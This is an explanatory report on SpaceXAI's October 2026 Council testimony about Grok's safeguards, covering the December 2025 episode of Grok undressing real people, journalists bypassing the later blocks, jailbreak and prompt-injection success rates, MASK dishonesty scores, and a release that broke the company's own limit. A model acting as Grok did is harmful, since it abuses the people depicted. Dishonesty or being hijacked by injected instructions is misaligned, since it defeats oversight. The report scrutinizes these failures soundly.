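# SpaceXAI's October 2026 testimony on Grok's safeguards and why the New York City Council rejected it

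## The company, the chatbot and the Council

On Friday, 16 October 2026, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, senior manager of global government affairs at Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company SpaceXAI, testified under oath to the New York City Council about the safety of Grok, the company's chatbot. She appeared under a subpoena, a binding order to testify, which the Council had issued to SpaceXAI in late September after the company did not answer an invitation. Despite the subpoena, SpaceXAI missed the first hearing on 5 October. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* quotes the Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, calling the testimony "simply unacceptable". In Periódico Zócalo's *Nueva York reprueba respuestas de SpaceX sobre seguridad de su IA* (2026), she also calls the answers completely unsatisfactory and not credible.

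### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk and eleven researchers founded the company as xAI in March 2023, early in the investment rush that followed ChatGPT. They set it up in Nevada as a public-benefit corporation, which commits a business to a social purpose alongside profit. xAI had dropped that status by May 2024. Musk said in 2023 that a politically correct AI would be dangerous and that his would be "maximally truth-seeking".

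Two mergers made this start-up a division of a much larger group. In March 2025 xAI bought X Corp., the owner of the social network X (formerly Twitter), in a share exchange that valued X at $33 billion after debt and xAI at $80 billion. One company then owned both the chatbot and the network where many people used it. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. By the end of March all eleven researchers who had founded xAI with Musk were gone, and in April Michael Nicolls, a senior executive of SpaceX's satellite internet business Starlink, became xAI's president. In 2025 the business had more than 1,200 employees, revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of twice that.

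Musk announced in May 2026 that xAI would no longer be a separate company, and the name SpaceXAI followed in July. It was in official use by July 28, when Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, wrote to Musk as SpaceXAI's chief executive about the company's data centers.

The name changed again just before the Council hearing. On 4 October Musk posted that he would rename the unit SpaceXSI, after President Trump had pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the Reuters report in Daily Maverick, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, noted that Musk had folded xAI into SpaceX only months earlier. The company's website and legal terms used the new name by 13 October, so it was already trading as SpaceXSI when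 Castillo Madrid took the oath, and it still is. The Council kept to SpaceXAI. Other accounts, including CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) and ABC Color's *Concejo de Nueva York califica de “poco creíbles” las respuestas de SpaceX* (2026), used SpaceX. All of them refer to the same witness and AI business.

### What Grok does

Grok is both a chatbot and the family of large language models it runs on. These models are programs that learn to produce language by training on huge quantities of text. xAI released Grok in November 2023. The current language model on the day of the hearing was Grok 4.7, released on 21 September.

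Grok gained image features later, in stages. Grok-2, released in August 2024, was the first version that could generate images, and that December xAI released its own image model, Aurora. In March 2025 the company added editing, which let a user upload a photo, describe a change and get back an altered version. This was the important step for the Council's purposes because an edit usually starts from a photograph of a real person, while an image generated from a written description may show nobody in particular.

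People can use Grok through its website, its phone apps, the screens of Tesla cars and X. On X, a user can call on Grok in a public thread, and its reply, including any image, appears there as a post. An image can therefore be published before the user has seen it and decided whether to share it. From December 2025, Grok drew worldwide criticism for producing sexual or undressed pictures of real people without their consent.

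### The Council and its Committee on Technology

Section 21 of the New York City Charter makes the Council the city's legislative body. The Council has 51 members (Stan, 2026, *'These firms owe it to the public'*), who choose a Speaker from among themselves. The Speaker leads the Council and largely sets its agenda. Menin held her first regular meeting as Speaker on 15 January 2026, when the Council approved her leadership team and the year's committee assignments, listed in full in the New York City Council's *Speaker Menin also marks first Stated Meeting as Speaker* (2026). A Speaker can also put an issue before the public by calling a hearing on it. Menin has done this on subjects other than technology. According to a New York City Council announcement, she has called on the presidents of ten colleges and universities to testify under oath on 8 December.

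Most of the legislative work happens in committees. According to the New York City Council's *Committees* page, each has a chair and at least five members, meets at least once a month, and hears a bill before the whole Council considers it. The Committee on Technology, which held the 16 October hearing, has the minimum of five members. Its chair is Carmen De La Rosa, whom The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026) identifies as the member for Marble Hill. The January assignments gave her four colleagues: Farías, Gutiérrez, Hanif and Won.

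The committee usually deals with the city's own technology, so SpaceXAI, an AI company headquartered in Texas, was an unusual witness. The New York City Council's *Committee on Technology* page lists the committee's remit as technology in New York City, the municipal information technology department, the Mayor's Office of Media and Entertainment, the city's television channel and the use of technology to spread public information. The Council's *Committee on Technology Holds Oversight Hearing on Cybersecurity of NYC Agencies* (2024) describes a typical session. After a series of breaches at city agencies and their vendors, members asked the mayor's administration what it had done about the security measures that executive orders and a local law required.

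The Charter nevertheless gives committees considerable authority. The text hosted by American Legal Publishing requires each standing committee to hold at least one hearing a year on every agency under its jurisdiction. It also lets committees investigate the city's affairs and matters relating "to any other powers of the council", and for that purpose they may require people to attend, take their testimony under oath and demand documents. The power to make law is the obvious link to a private company, because members may want to know how a product works before they decide whether the city needs a rule about it. A letter from Menin and a Council attorney, which Stan quotes from CNBC's reporting, described the AI inquiry in those terms.

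At an oversight hearing, council members question witnesses in public to find out how something works and whether new laws are needed. They can follow up with letters, further hearings or bills, which are known by their introduction numbers until they become law. No judge presides, and the hearing does not produce a ruling on whether a company has broken the law. When Speaker Menin condemned a witness's answers, she was giving her own public judgment of them.

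### What the oath adds

A speaker can be charged with perjury for a false statement made under oath, but not for the same statement made at a press conference. The New York State Senate's *Perjury and related offenses; definitions of terms* defines testimony as any oral statement made under oath before a court, body or agency with legal authority to hear it, and the Charter gives Council committees that authority. People who prefer not to swear can make an affirmation, which has the same force. Under the same section, as reproduced by FindLaw, a person swears falsely when he intentionally makes a false statement that he does not believe to be true. If the false statement is testimony and is material to the proceeding, the offense is perjury in the first degree, a class D felony under the New York State Senate's *Perjury in the first degree* (2014).

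The definition of perjury is narrow. A witness does not commit it by being sincerely mistaken, truthfully saying that she does not know, or offering to have a colleague look into the matter. The oath therefore gives a company's representative a strong reason to avoid saying anything false but much less reason to arrive well informed, and it may even favor a witness with little to say. Calling testimony "not credible" is also much weaker than accusing someone of a felony, which would require proof of what the witness believed when she spoke.

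### Where safeguards sit

Much of the questioning concerned safeguards, the measures a developer takes to stop a model from producing harmful output. Developers can apply them at several stages, from collecting training pictures to delivering an image, and companies differ in which they use and how strictly. Moderation means finding and removing harmful content after someone has requested or posted it, and acting on the accounts behind it.

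Take one request. A user uploads a photograph of a colleague, fully clothed, and asks the chatbot to undress her.

The earliest safeguard is to remove sexual images from the training data. An image model learns from a very large collection of pictures with descriptions, and it draws best what resembles something in that collection. If the developer removed the sexual images, the model has few examples to draw on, and the edit should come back botched or with the clothes still in place. But removing them also makes the model worse at medical illustration and life drawing, and some sexual pictures will slip past any filter on so large a collection. A developer who discovers the problem after release must either retrain the model or rely on later safeguards.

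In a chatbot, a language model usually reads the request before the image model draws anything. In refusal training, the developer shows the language model many examples of requests paired with the desired replies, and adjusts it until it gives the same kind of reply to new requests. Here it should decline and pass nothing on to the image model. The training produces a strong tendency to refuse but does not guarantee it, so a model may decline one request and later carry out a very similar one.

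For that reason, developers often add a classifier, a separate program that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable. It scores the text and the uploaded photograph together, because a portrait of a colleague and a request for a nude figure can each be acceptable alone but abusive in combination. The system blocks any request that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer abusive edits through but blocks more innocent ones, such as a shop's swimwear pictures, so the company has to decide which error is worse.

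Consent is harder to check, because an edited picture of a woman who agreed to the edit may be identical to one of a woman who did not. Software therefore can't enforce a rule against *nonconsensual* images from the image alone. The developer can forbid sexual edits of all real people, including adults who agreed, or require separate proof of consent. If it does neither, it is relying on the user's word that the person consented.

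If the request passes the earlier checks and the image model produces a picture, another classifier can examine it before the user sees it. This check catches what the earlier ones tend to miss, since innocuous wording sometimes produces a sexual image. It can also compare the picture with the uploaded photo to see whether the person's clothes have been removed. The classifier should withhold the picture if it finds either problem, because this is the last check before the user receives the image.

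Developers stack safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, but this helps less if they all miss the same requests. Suppose, for illustration, that refusal training, the check on the request and the check on the finished image each miss one undressing request in ten. If their misses are independent, one request in a thousand gets past all three, and 100,000 attempts yield about 100 pictures. If all three miss the same requests, those attempts yield 10,000. Such shared misses are a real danger when a developer builds and tests the safeguards on the same examples. A single picture shows that every safeguard in its path was absent or failed on that occasion, but working out how often this happens requires the company's own counts of attempts, blocks and misses.

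Account limits restrict the person making the requests. A company can require a login, check ages, reserve image tools for paying customers, whose identity is easier to trace, cap the number of pictures per day, and suspend people who keep asking for forbidden ones. These limits need not stop the first request about the colleague, but they should stop repeated attempts, and they leave a record that investigators can use. Requiring payment is a weak safeguard by itself, since a subscriber can make the same request as anyone else.

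If the picture reaches a social network, moderation is the only remaining safeguard. The colleague or a bystander reports the post, or software recognizes it as a copy of an image that moderators have already removed. The network should then take it down quickly, look for other copies and act against the account. A firm that runs only an image generator cannot track the picture once the user has downloaded it, but SpaceXAI owns both Grok and X, so it can trace an offending post back to the request that produced it. But moderation starts only after the harm has begun, and taking down a post does not remove the copies that people have already saved.

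## Grok's safeguards before the hearing

By September 2026 SpaceXAI had a risk framework for deciding whether a model was safe enough to release, an acceptable use policy for Grok's users, and model cards, which reported on the testing of individual versions. These documents covered weapons, hacking and dishonesty in detail but contained very little about sexual images of real people, even though such images had caused Grok's worst public failure the winter before.

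### The risk framework

The latest framework took effect on 30 June 2026, just before the company changed its name. It covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model (xAI, 2026). It does not list nonconsensual sexualized images. The company may also "identify and assess other risks", which could include such images, but the framework does not require it to test for them.

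Before a release, the company is supposed to identify what could go wrong, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and decide whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" with a margin to spare. The tests can include benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), expert attempts to break the safeguards, and studies of how much the model helps someone do something dangerous. The company promises not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. It may then limit who gets which features, add controls or reassess the risk. But the framework sets no numerical threshold that outsiders could use to tell when a risk becomes unacceptable, and the company makes the final decision based on its overall judgment of the evidence.

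The company's commitments for after a release are weaker. If something goes badly wrong, it "may" cut off the accounts involved, temporarily shut the system down and hold a post-mortem. But it commits to investigating critical incidents and to reporting them to the authorities where the law requires it.

The previous version of the framework, dated 30 December 2025, set two numerical limits for releasing a model (xAI, 2025). The model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that the company had built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It should also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a public benchmark called MASK, which compares what a model says when it has a reason to lie with what it says when asked separately what it believes. An answer counts as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

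The honesty limit was already part of the company's policy in August 2025, and it immediately drew criticism. The industry watchdog AI Lab Watch argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the 50% limit on lying was far too high, and more lenient than it sounded, because a model that isn't lying may be evading the question. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14%, and evaded or did something else in the remaining 23%. A model could therefore meet the limit and still answer honestly much less than half the time. AI Lab Watch also objected that an honest model can have bad goals, and that a score becomes less informative once a developer trains a model to improve it.

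xAI (2025) dated its first framework with the limit 20 August. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model, which was above the limit. The company released the model anyway, saying that it was meant for coding and that few people would use it as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". The watchdog AI Lab Watch noticed the breach, and the technology news site The Information then reported it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of "violating the safety policy, and trying to do so quietly". The company had published the figure in the model card, but without mentioning that it exceeded the limit.

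So a missed threshold did not stop a release. In the December version, written after this episode, xAI made the flexibility explicit, writing that the benefits of releasing a model might conceivably outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified. The June 2026 version dropped both numbers. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, still reported that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The June text gives no figures for these thresholds, so a reader can't check the claim.

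In the June version of the framework, xAI also left out two promises it had made to employees in December: that they could anonymously report departures from the framework without retaliation, and that whistleblower protections covered anyone who reported an imminent threat to public safety to the government. The June version did mention "employee escalation" as one way of discovering incidents.

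### The rules for users

The acceptable use policy is much more direct about images. The version effective 14 August (SpaceXAI, 2026) forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's likeness to place them in an intimate or sexual context. Separate clauses forbid pornographic depictions of real people and sexualizing or exploiting children. The ban on undressing has no exception for people who agreed to it, so applying it doesn't require proof of consent.

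However, the policy sets rules for customers. It prohibits users from asking for an undressed picture of a colleague, but it includes no promise that Grok will refuse. Users who break the rules risk suspension or the loss of their account. The company does not say how many violations would lead to either penalty, or set a deadline for acting on complaints. People can report an image through a menu in Grok or by email, and the company promises to pass on anything that looks like child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports.

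An earlier version of the policy, which took effect on 2 January 2025, already warned of suspension and termination (xAI, 2025). The company's rules also prohibited sexualizing children before Grok began doing so in public the following winter. Musk responded by putting the responsibility on users. He wrote on X on 3 January 2026 that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

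### What the company measured

On its undated *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, but it has not always done so on time. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4* (2025). The company said it had tested the model internally, and the card it later published is dated 20 August. The gap was shorter for Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI launched on 8 July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. That card is dated 14 July. SpaceXAI appears to have published only an announcement for Grok 4.7, its newest model at the time of the hearing.

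For the central test in the cards, the company sends the model thousands of requests that it should refuse, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. A second model judges whether the first one refused, and the failure rate is the share of requests that the first one answered. The table lists these rates beside the MASK results.

| Model | Date of card | Harmful chat requests answered | Dishonesty under pressure |
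|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 0% | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 5–7% | 46–49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 1.1% | 0.67%, new grading |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 0.93% | 1.90%, new grading |

The scores in each column aren't fully comparable. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI admitted that, because of a settings error, the refusal results in its earlier cards came only from English requests. The 5–7% for Grok 4.1 may therefore reflect a harder test rather than a worse model. For the honesty scores of Grok 4.5 and 4.6, the company stopped counting an answer as a lie when the model was obviously playing a role. That change must account for part of the fall from 27% to under 2%, but the cards don't show how much. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also describes the honesty score as a "release indicator rather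 than a pass/fail result", so by July 2026 the company no longer treated the score as a limit.

Grok did much worse on some other tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model refused nearly every harmful request in conversation but went along with 30% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks a model to commit fraud, harassment or cybercrime using software tools. On another benchmark, attackers took control of the model in 33% of attempts by hiding instructions in material it was reading. xAI also tested the model with system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives it) that encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI said this was because the new model was better at following system prompts, including those that encourage misuse.

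Filters in front of the model had a similar weakness. For Grok 4.1, the filter for dangerous biology missed 3% of plain requests and 20% of requests that included an attack designed to fool it. The chemistry filter missed 0% and 12%. The 20% miss rate did not necessarily break the 1-in-20 limit, because the model could still refuse requests that the filter missed. But an average over ordinary requests can obscure how much more often a filter fails under attack.

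By August 2026 the published results were better. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of standard jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's training) and refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request in its internal tests. But the failure rate on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. There were no failures on the child-safety test.

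None of the five cards reports how often Grok refuses to undress a person in a photograph. The child-safety result does not measure this either, because Grok 4.6 produces only text. Grok's pictures come from a separate system, Grok Imagine, which a language model such as Grok 4.20 can call on when it runs on X or the Grok website. Even perfect scores for refusing in text would not show that the image tool refuses to undress people. Grok 4.6 was also not yet in the consumer apps or on X when SpaceXAI published its card.

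SpaceXAI wrote in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (21 September 2026) that its latest model had "an entirely new safeguard stack" and was the strongest it had tested on refusals. The announcement's most specific safety figure is that Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky hacking-related requests on an internal test. The announcement does not discuss images.

### The image episode

In the last days of December 2025, users on X discovered that they could reply to a photograph of a woman, tag Grok and ask it to show her in a bikini or less clothing, all without her knowledge. Grok often complied and posted the result in the thread. The image features were free on X, within daily limits.

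On 2 January, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) described images of minors in minimal clothing, which Grok had published on X in apparent violation of xAI's own policy. The images later came down, and xAI did not respond to requests for comment. On 14 January, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero". His statement did not really address the report, which was about minors who were partly clothed.

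Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, reviewed 24 hours of images posted by the Grok account in early January and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, also gives a figure of nearly 6,700 an hour, but describes it as the number of requests.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures that Grok had posted on X over 11 days from 29 December. It estimated from the sample that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualized, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Sexualized pictures are a broader category than nonconsensual ones, and the group included people in swimwear. It did not look at the requests, so it couldn't separate edits of real photographs from pictures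 that Grok had invented. The total is good evidence of how readily Grok made sexual images, but it doesn't show how many people were victims.

The company's first restriction was a paywall, introduced on X on 9 January, when users who asked Grok to generate or edit images began receiving a message that they needed a subscription. Subscribers could still make the same requests. The standalone Grok app also still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting" and "not effective", according to Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026). Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said that putting the feature behind a paywall instead of removing it was "a business model".

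On 14 January, the company announced the more serious restriction, "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. It said the measures applied to everyone on X, including subscribers. The statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), was narrower than the headlines because it was about the Grok account on X. The restriction was also limited by location. According to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026), the bot would no longer make pictures of real people in a state of undress "where it is illegal".

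Journalists soon got past the restrictions. Peters (2026), in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, found that it was still easy to have Grok edit photographs of real people into sexualized poses. In a larger test by Reuters, nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized versions, often telling Grok that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The drop from 82% to 67% is small, and with so few requests it could be due to chance. The reporters also found that Grok's public account was producing fewer such pictures. The restrictions had apparently reduced what appeared on X much more than what users could get in private. When asked about the findings, xAI sent its usual automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

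Complaints continued into the spring. Harrison Dupré's *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* tracked whether anything had changed. After an NBC report in April, X's safety team said its rules barred people from making explicit deepfakes of anyone without consent and "from using our tools to undress real people". Later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described sexualized images and videos of famous women on Grok's own website. The company said it had new safeguards to block explicit nonconsensual deepfakes but did not answer questions about the material on the site, which disappeared shortly afterwards. The files may have predated the new safeguards, so they don't prove that Grok was still making such images, but they do show that the company's moderation had missed them until reporters asked.

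Andy Edser of PC Gamer reported that SpaceX's filing to sell shares to the public listed Grok's "spicy mode", which allows more explicit material, among the risks to investors.

### Official investigations

The episode led to investigations by regulators with far stronger powers than a city council. California Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating in January whether the images broke state law. He called the "avalanche" of images "shocking" and urged xAI to act immediately. The company announced its block a day or so later. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

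The European Commission followed on 26 January, examining whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the network, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether X had misused Europeans' personal data, which includes their photographs. In the United States, state lawsuits came only in November 2026, after the hearing.

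These investigations do not establish wrongdoing, but they meant that lawyers in several jurisdictions were already asking the company about the same safeguards when the Council called it in. A witness under oath therefore had good reason to be careful with any answer those lawyers might use.

### Outside tests of dangerous requests

Independent evidence on how Grok handles dangerous requests in text is thinner, and the results vary with the version and the type of attack. Two days after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, broke its safeguards by combining two jailbreaks that lead a model toward a forbidden answer over several turns. The method produced instructions for a Molotov cocktail in 67% of attempts, for methamphetamine in 50% and for a toxin in 30%. SpaceXAI later included one of the two techniques, called Crescendo, in its own tests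 and reported that 1.0% of long attacks of this general kind succeeded against Grok 4.6. That suggests a large improvement, although SpaceXAI chose the attacks and graded the answers itself.

Scale AI, an outside company that supplies training data and evaluations, found that Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 each handled 97.9% of its requests about radiological and nuclear weapons correctly. SpaceXAI also reported that Grok 4.7 had the highest score on a biosafety benchmark from the biotechnology company LatchBio, though its 62.4% was well short of full marks.

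In January 2026, Common Sense Media tested the whole product instead of one model, using Grok's phone app, its website and the Grok account on X. It rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". The testers found poor age checks and failing content moderation, and Torney said that Kids Mode, the setting meant for children, did not work. This assessment is closest to the Council's concerns because it covered what a New York teenager would encounter. But it was nine months old by the hearing, and several new models had come out since.

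xAI also gave outside testers early access to Grok 4.20 to examine its refusals, mainly for catastrophic risks, and its tendency to deceive. The model card doesn't include the testers' names or results.

### What Council members could check

The ban on undressing real people was the easiest promise to check, because anyone with an account and a willing subject could test it, as Menin later did. To learn how often the safeguards failed, council members could ask the company how many such requests Grok had received after 14 January, how many it had blocked and how many pictures had got through. The company's records should also show whether the block covered the Grok app and website as well as X.

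Members could also ask what had happened to the people who made the pictures. Users who break the policy risk suspension or termination, so the company should know how many accounts it had suspended or closed. It should also know how many reports it had sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and how long it took to remove an image after a complaint, since xAI had promised to "take every report seriously".

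In its framework, the company had promised since June to release a model only after finding its risks acceptable, so someone must have judged Grok 4.7's risks acceptable before 21 September. A witness could say who made that decision, what thresholds they applied, whether they considered sexual images, and where the model card was.

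## How the Council obtained the testimony

Menin took office promising to use subpoenas more. In January 2026, Inside Political Law's *New York City Council poised to reinvigorate investigative authorities* (2026) reported that she planned to subpoena private parties, which would be a first for the Council, as part of a campaign against what she called "bad actor corporations". In August she still had not issued any subpoenas, as City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) pointed out. She issued her first a month later, to SpaceXAI.

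### From invitation to subpoena

In September, Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, resigned and warned publicly that AI could escape human control. Within days, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all agreed that development needed to slow down, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). President Trump called the fears a "hoax", and at the end of the month he signed an agreement that largely left the companies to police themselves. AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, had also broken into computer systems in a series of incidents.

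Menin wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI between 15 and 17 September, asking them to take part in a hearing on 5 October. She gave them until Friday 25 September to answer. Only Meta agreed by then. Menin authorized subpoenas for the other four, to be served from 9 a.m. on Monday, and three of them agreed over the weekend. Stan reported that Anthropic confirmed late on Sunday, hours before its subpoena was due.

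| Company | Response to Menin | Witness on 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Accepted the invitation | Shane Cahill, director of AI policy and legislation |
| OpenAI | Agreed on 27 September, under threat of subpoena | Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations |
| Google | Declined, then agreed on 27 September | Alice Friend, global director of AI and emerging tech policy |
| Anthropic | Declined, then agreed late on 27 September | Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team |
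| SpaceXAI | Did not answer; subpoenaed on 28 September | None |

So SpaceXAI was not the only company reluctant to testify. It was the only one that let the deadline and the threat both pass.

Menin and Nwamaka Ejebe, the Council's general counsel, issued the subpoena on 28 September. It was addressed to Musk and SpaceX's AI unit and required Musk "or another representative" of the unit to testify on 5 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which drew on CNBC's reporting. The Council warned that failing to comply could bring penalties under city law. Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI*, noted that Menin had not used subpoena power before.

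The Council was investigating the whole AI industry to determine whether new risks to public safety, cybersecurity, the economy, privacy, consumers and businesses called for immediate legislation. The investigation did not begin as an inquiry into Grok, but Grok's images of real people fit easily under privacy and consumer protection.

### How a Council subpoena works

The City Charter gives the Council the power to demand testimony. It can investigate through its ordinary committees or with all its members sitting together as a Committee of the Whole, as it did on 5 October.

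The procedure comes from state law, mainly the Civil Practice Law and Rules. A member of a committee that has legal authority to take testimony can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. The Council must then serve it the same way as the summons that starts a lawsuit, for instance by delivering it to a company officer.

If the recipient ignores the subpoena, the Council has to apply to the State Supreme Court, which despite its name is New York's main trial court. The judge first decides whether the subpoena was authorized and, if it was, must order the recipient to comply. Without that order, the recipient cannot be punished for contempt of court.

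The penalties for ignoring the original subpoena are tiny for a company of SpaceX's size: up to $50 in costs and a further penalty of up to $50, plus any damages the failure caused. The court's order gives the subpoena its force, because anyone who disobeys the order risks contempt, with much larger fines and possibly jail. A judge can also send a sheriff to bring in a witness, and can jail a witness who appears but refuses, without reasonable cause, to answer a lawful and relevant question.

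A company that objects to a subpoena can ask the Council to withdraw or narrow it and, if that fails, ask the Supreme Court to quash it, without waiting for the Council to go to court. SpaceXAI had several possible arguments.

SpaceXAI's obvious objection was that it has its headquarters in Texas, and New York's power to compel witnesses generally stops at the state line. The Council could have replied that the company does business in New York by offering Grok and X to millions of people there. A judge would have had to decide whether that was enough to make the company send a witness. Musk had a stronger objection as an individual, since the state generally cannot summon someone who neither lives there nor is found there. The Council accepted another representative in his place, so it did not have to win that argument.

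SpaceXAI could also have challenged the city's authority to investigate how a company trains AI models that it sells worldwide. But New York courts usually quash an investigative subpoena only if it obviously cannot produce anything legitimate, or if the information sought is irrelevant to any proper inquiry. The Council had published a set of AI bills on 25 September, three days before it issued the subpoena, so it could point to specific legislation that the testimony would inform. That made such a challenge harder to win.

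Trade secrets and the confidentiality of legal advice might justify declining a particular question, but they would rarely excuse a company from attending. SpaceXAI also could not have relied on the right against self-incrimination, which individual witnesses have but corporations do not.

### The hearing on 5 October

The Committee of the Whole met at City Hall for just over ten hours and heard from 106 speakers, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, an archive run by the civic technology group BetaNYC. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reported that the city called it the first hearing of its kind in the world. The Council had earlier said only that it expected the first public testimony under oath from major AI companies since the recent incidents.

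Of the four company witnesses, only Graham ran a team that tests models, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities by trying to draw them out. The other three worked on policy. The witnesses told members that their products were already improving people's lives and that safety was a priority. Dwyer said OpenAI took its responsibility "very seriously" and mentioned the prospect of new cancer treatments.

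Menin asked who would be legally liable if a model caused serious financial harm or deaths, and then asked the companies to put a number on the risk of a catastrophe. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of them could. Meta's Cahill said he did not have the precise framework for quantifying it in front of him. BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* quotes Menin as replying that being unable to quantify the risk was "troubling at best".

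Her criticism was only partly fair. There is no accepted way to calculate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and declining to give a figure was more useful than inventing one under oath would have been. But companies can measure narrower things, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request, and they can say in advance what result would stop a release. SpaceXAI had removed limits of that kind from its own framework in June, so the same question would have been awkward for its witness too.

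Jumaane D. Williams asked the four which guardrail they would oppose most strongly, and why (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). Williams is the city's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog who can question witnesses at Council hearings. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that advanced AI needed regulating, but lawmakers may learn more about which rules would change a company's behavior from its objections than from its general support for regulation.

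Former employees were much blunter. Coxon, who had worked at one of the companies on the panel, said the companies worked on the principle of "move fast, break things, fix them later", which he thought suited a photo-sharing app but not a technology this powerful. He told members that, in his judgment, humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, called for more openness and slower development of the leading models. He rejected the argument that American companies must press on because China will, saying the United States should not let its own companies risk people's lives even if China later did the same.

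In *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, Chen (2026) also listed the whistleblower Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and city officials responsible for cybersecurity, consumer protection and emergencies among those due to appear. Menin had invited current and former employees of all the firms to come forward, publicly or in confidence.

SpaceXAI's absence left a gap in an otherwise fairly full account of the industry. The other four companies could speak for themselves on hacking and loss of control, which took up much of the discussion, but none of them could explain Grok's images.

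### Jess Asato's testimony

The Council heard from Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft in eastern England, who said Grok had been used against her. She testified about sexualized images of herself and about her lawsuit against the company.

She must have testified at the 5 October hearing, because *馬斯克 SpaceXAI 遭紐約傳喚作證 市議會聚焦 AI 倫理與潛在風險* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that described her testimony, was published on 14 October, two days before the second hearing. According to 葉, she told members that AI had to be safe for the whole world. BKReader's article about the 16 October hearing mentions her testimony directly after a sentence about the earlier hearing, so its wording could refer to either.

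Asato had campaigned against AI pornography and publicly criticized Musk and Grok. Earlier in 2026, users prompted Grok to make images of her. ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) described fake pictures of her in a bikini. Her complaint also cites a video that she says showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault.

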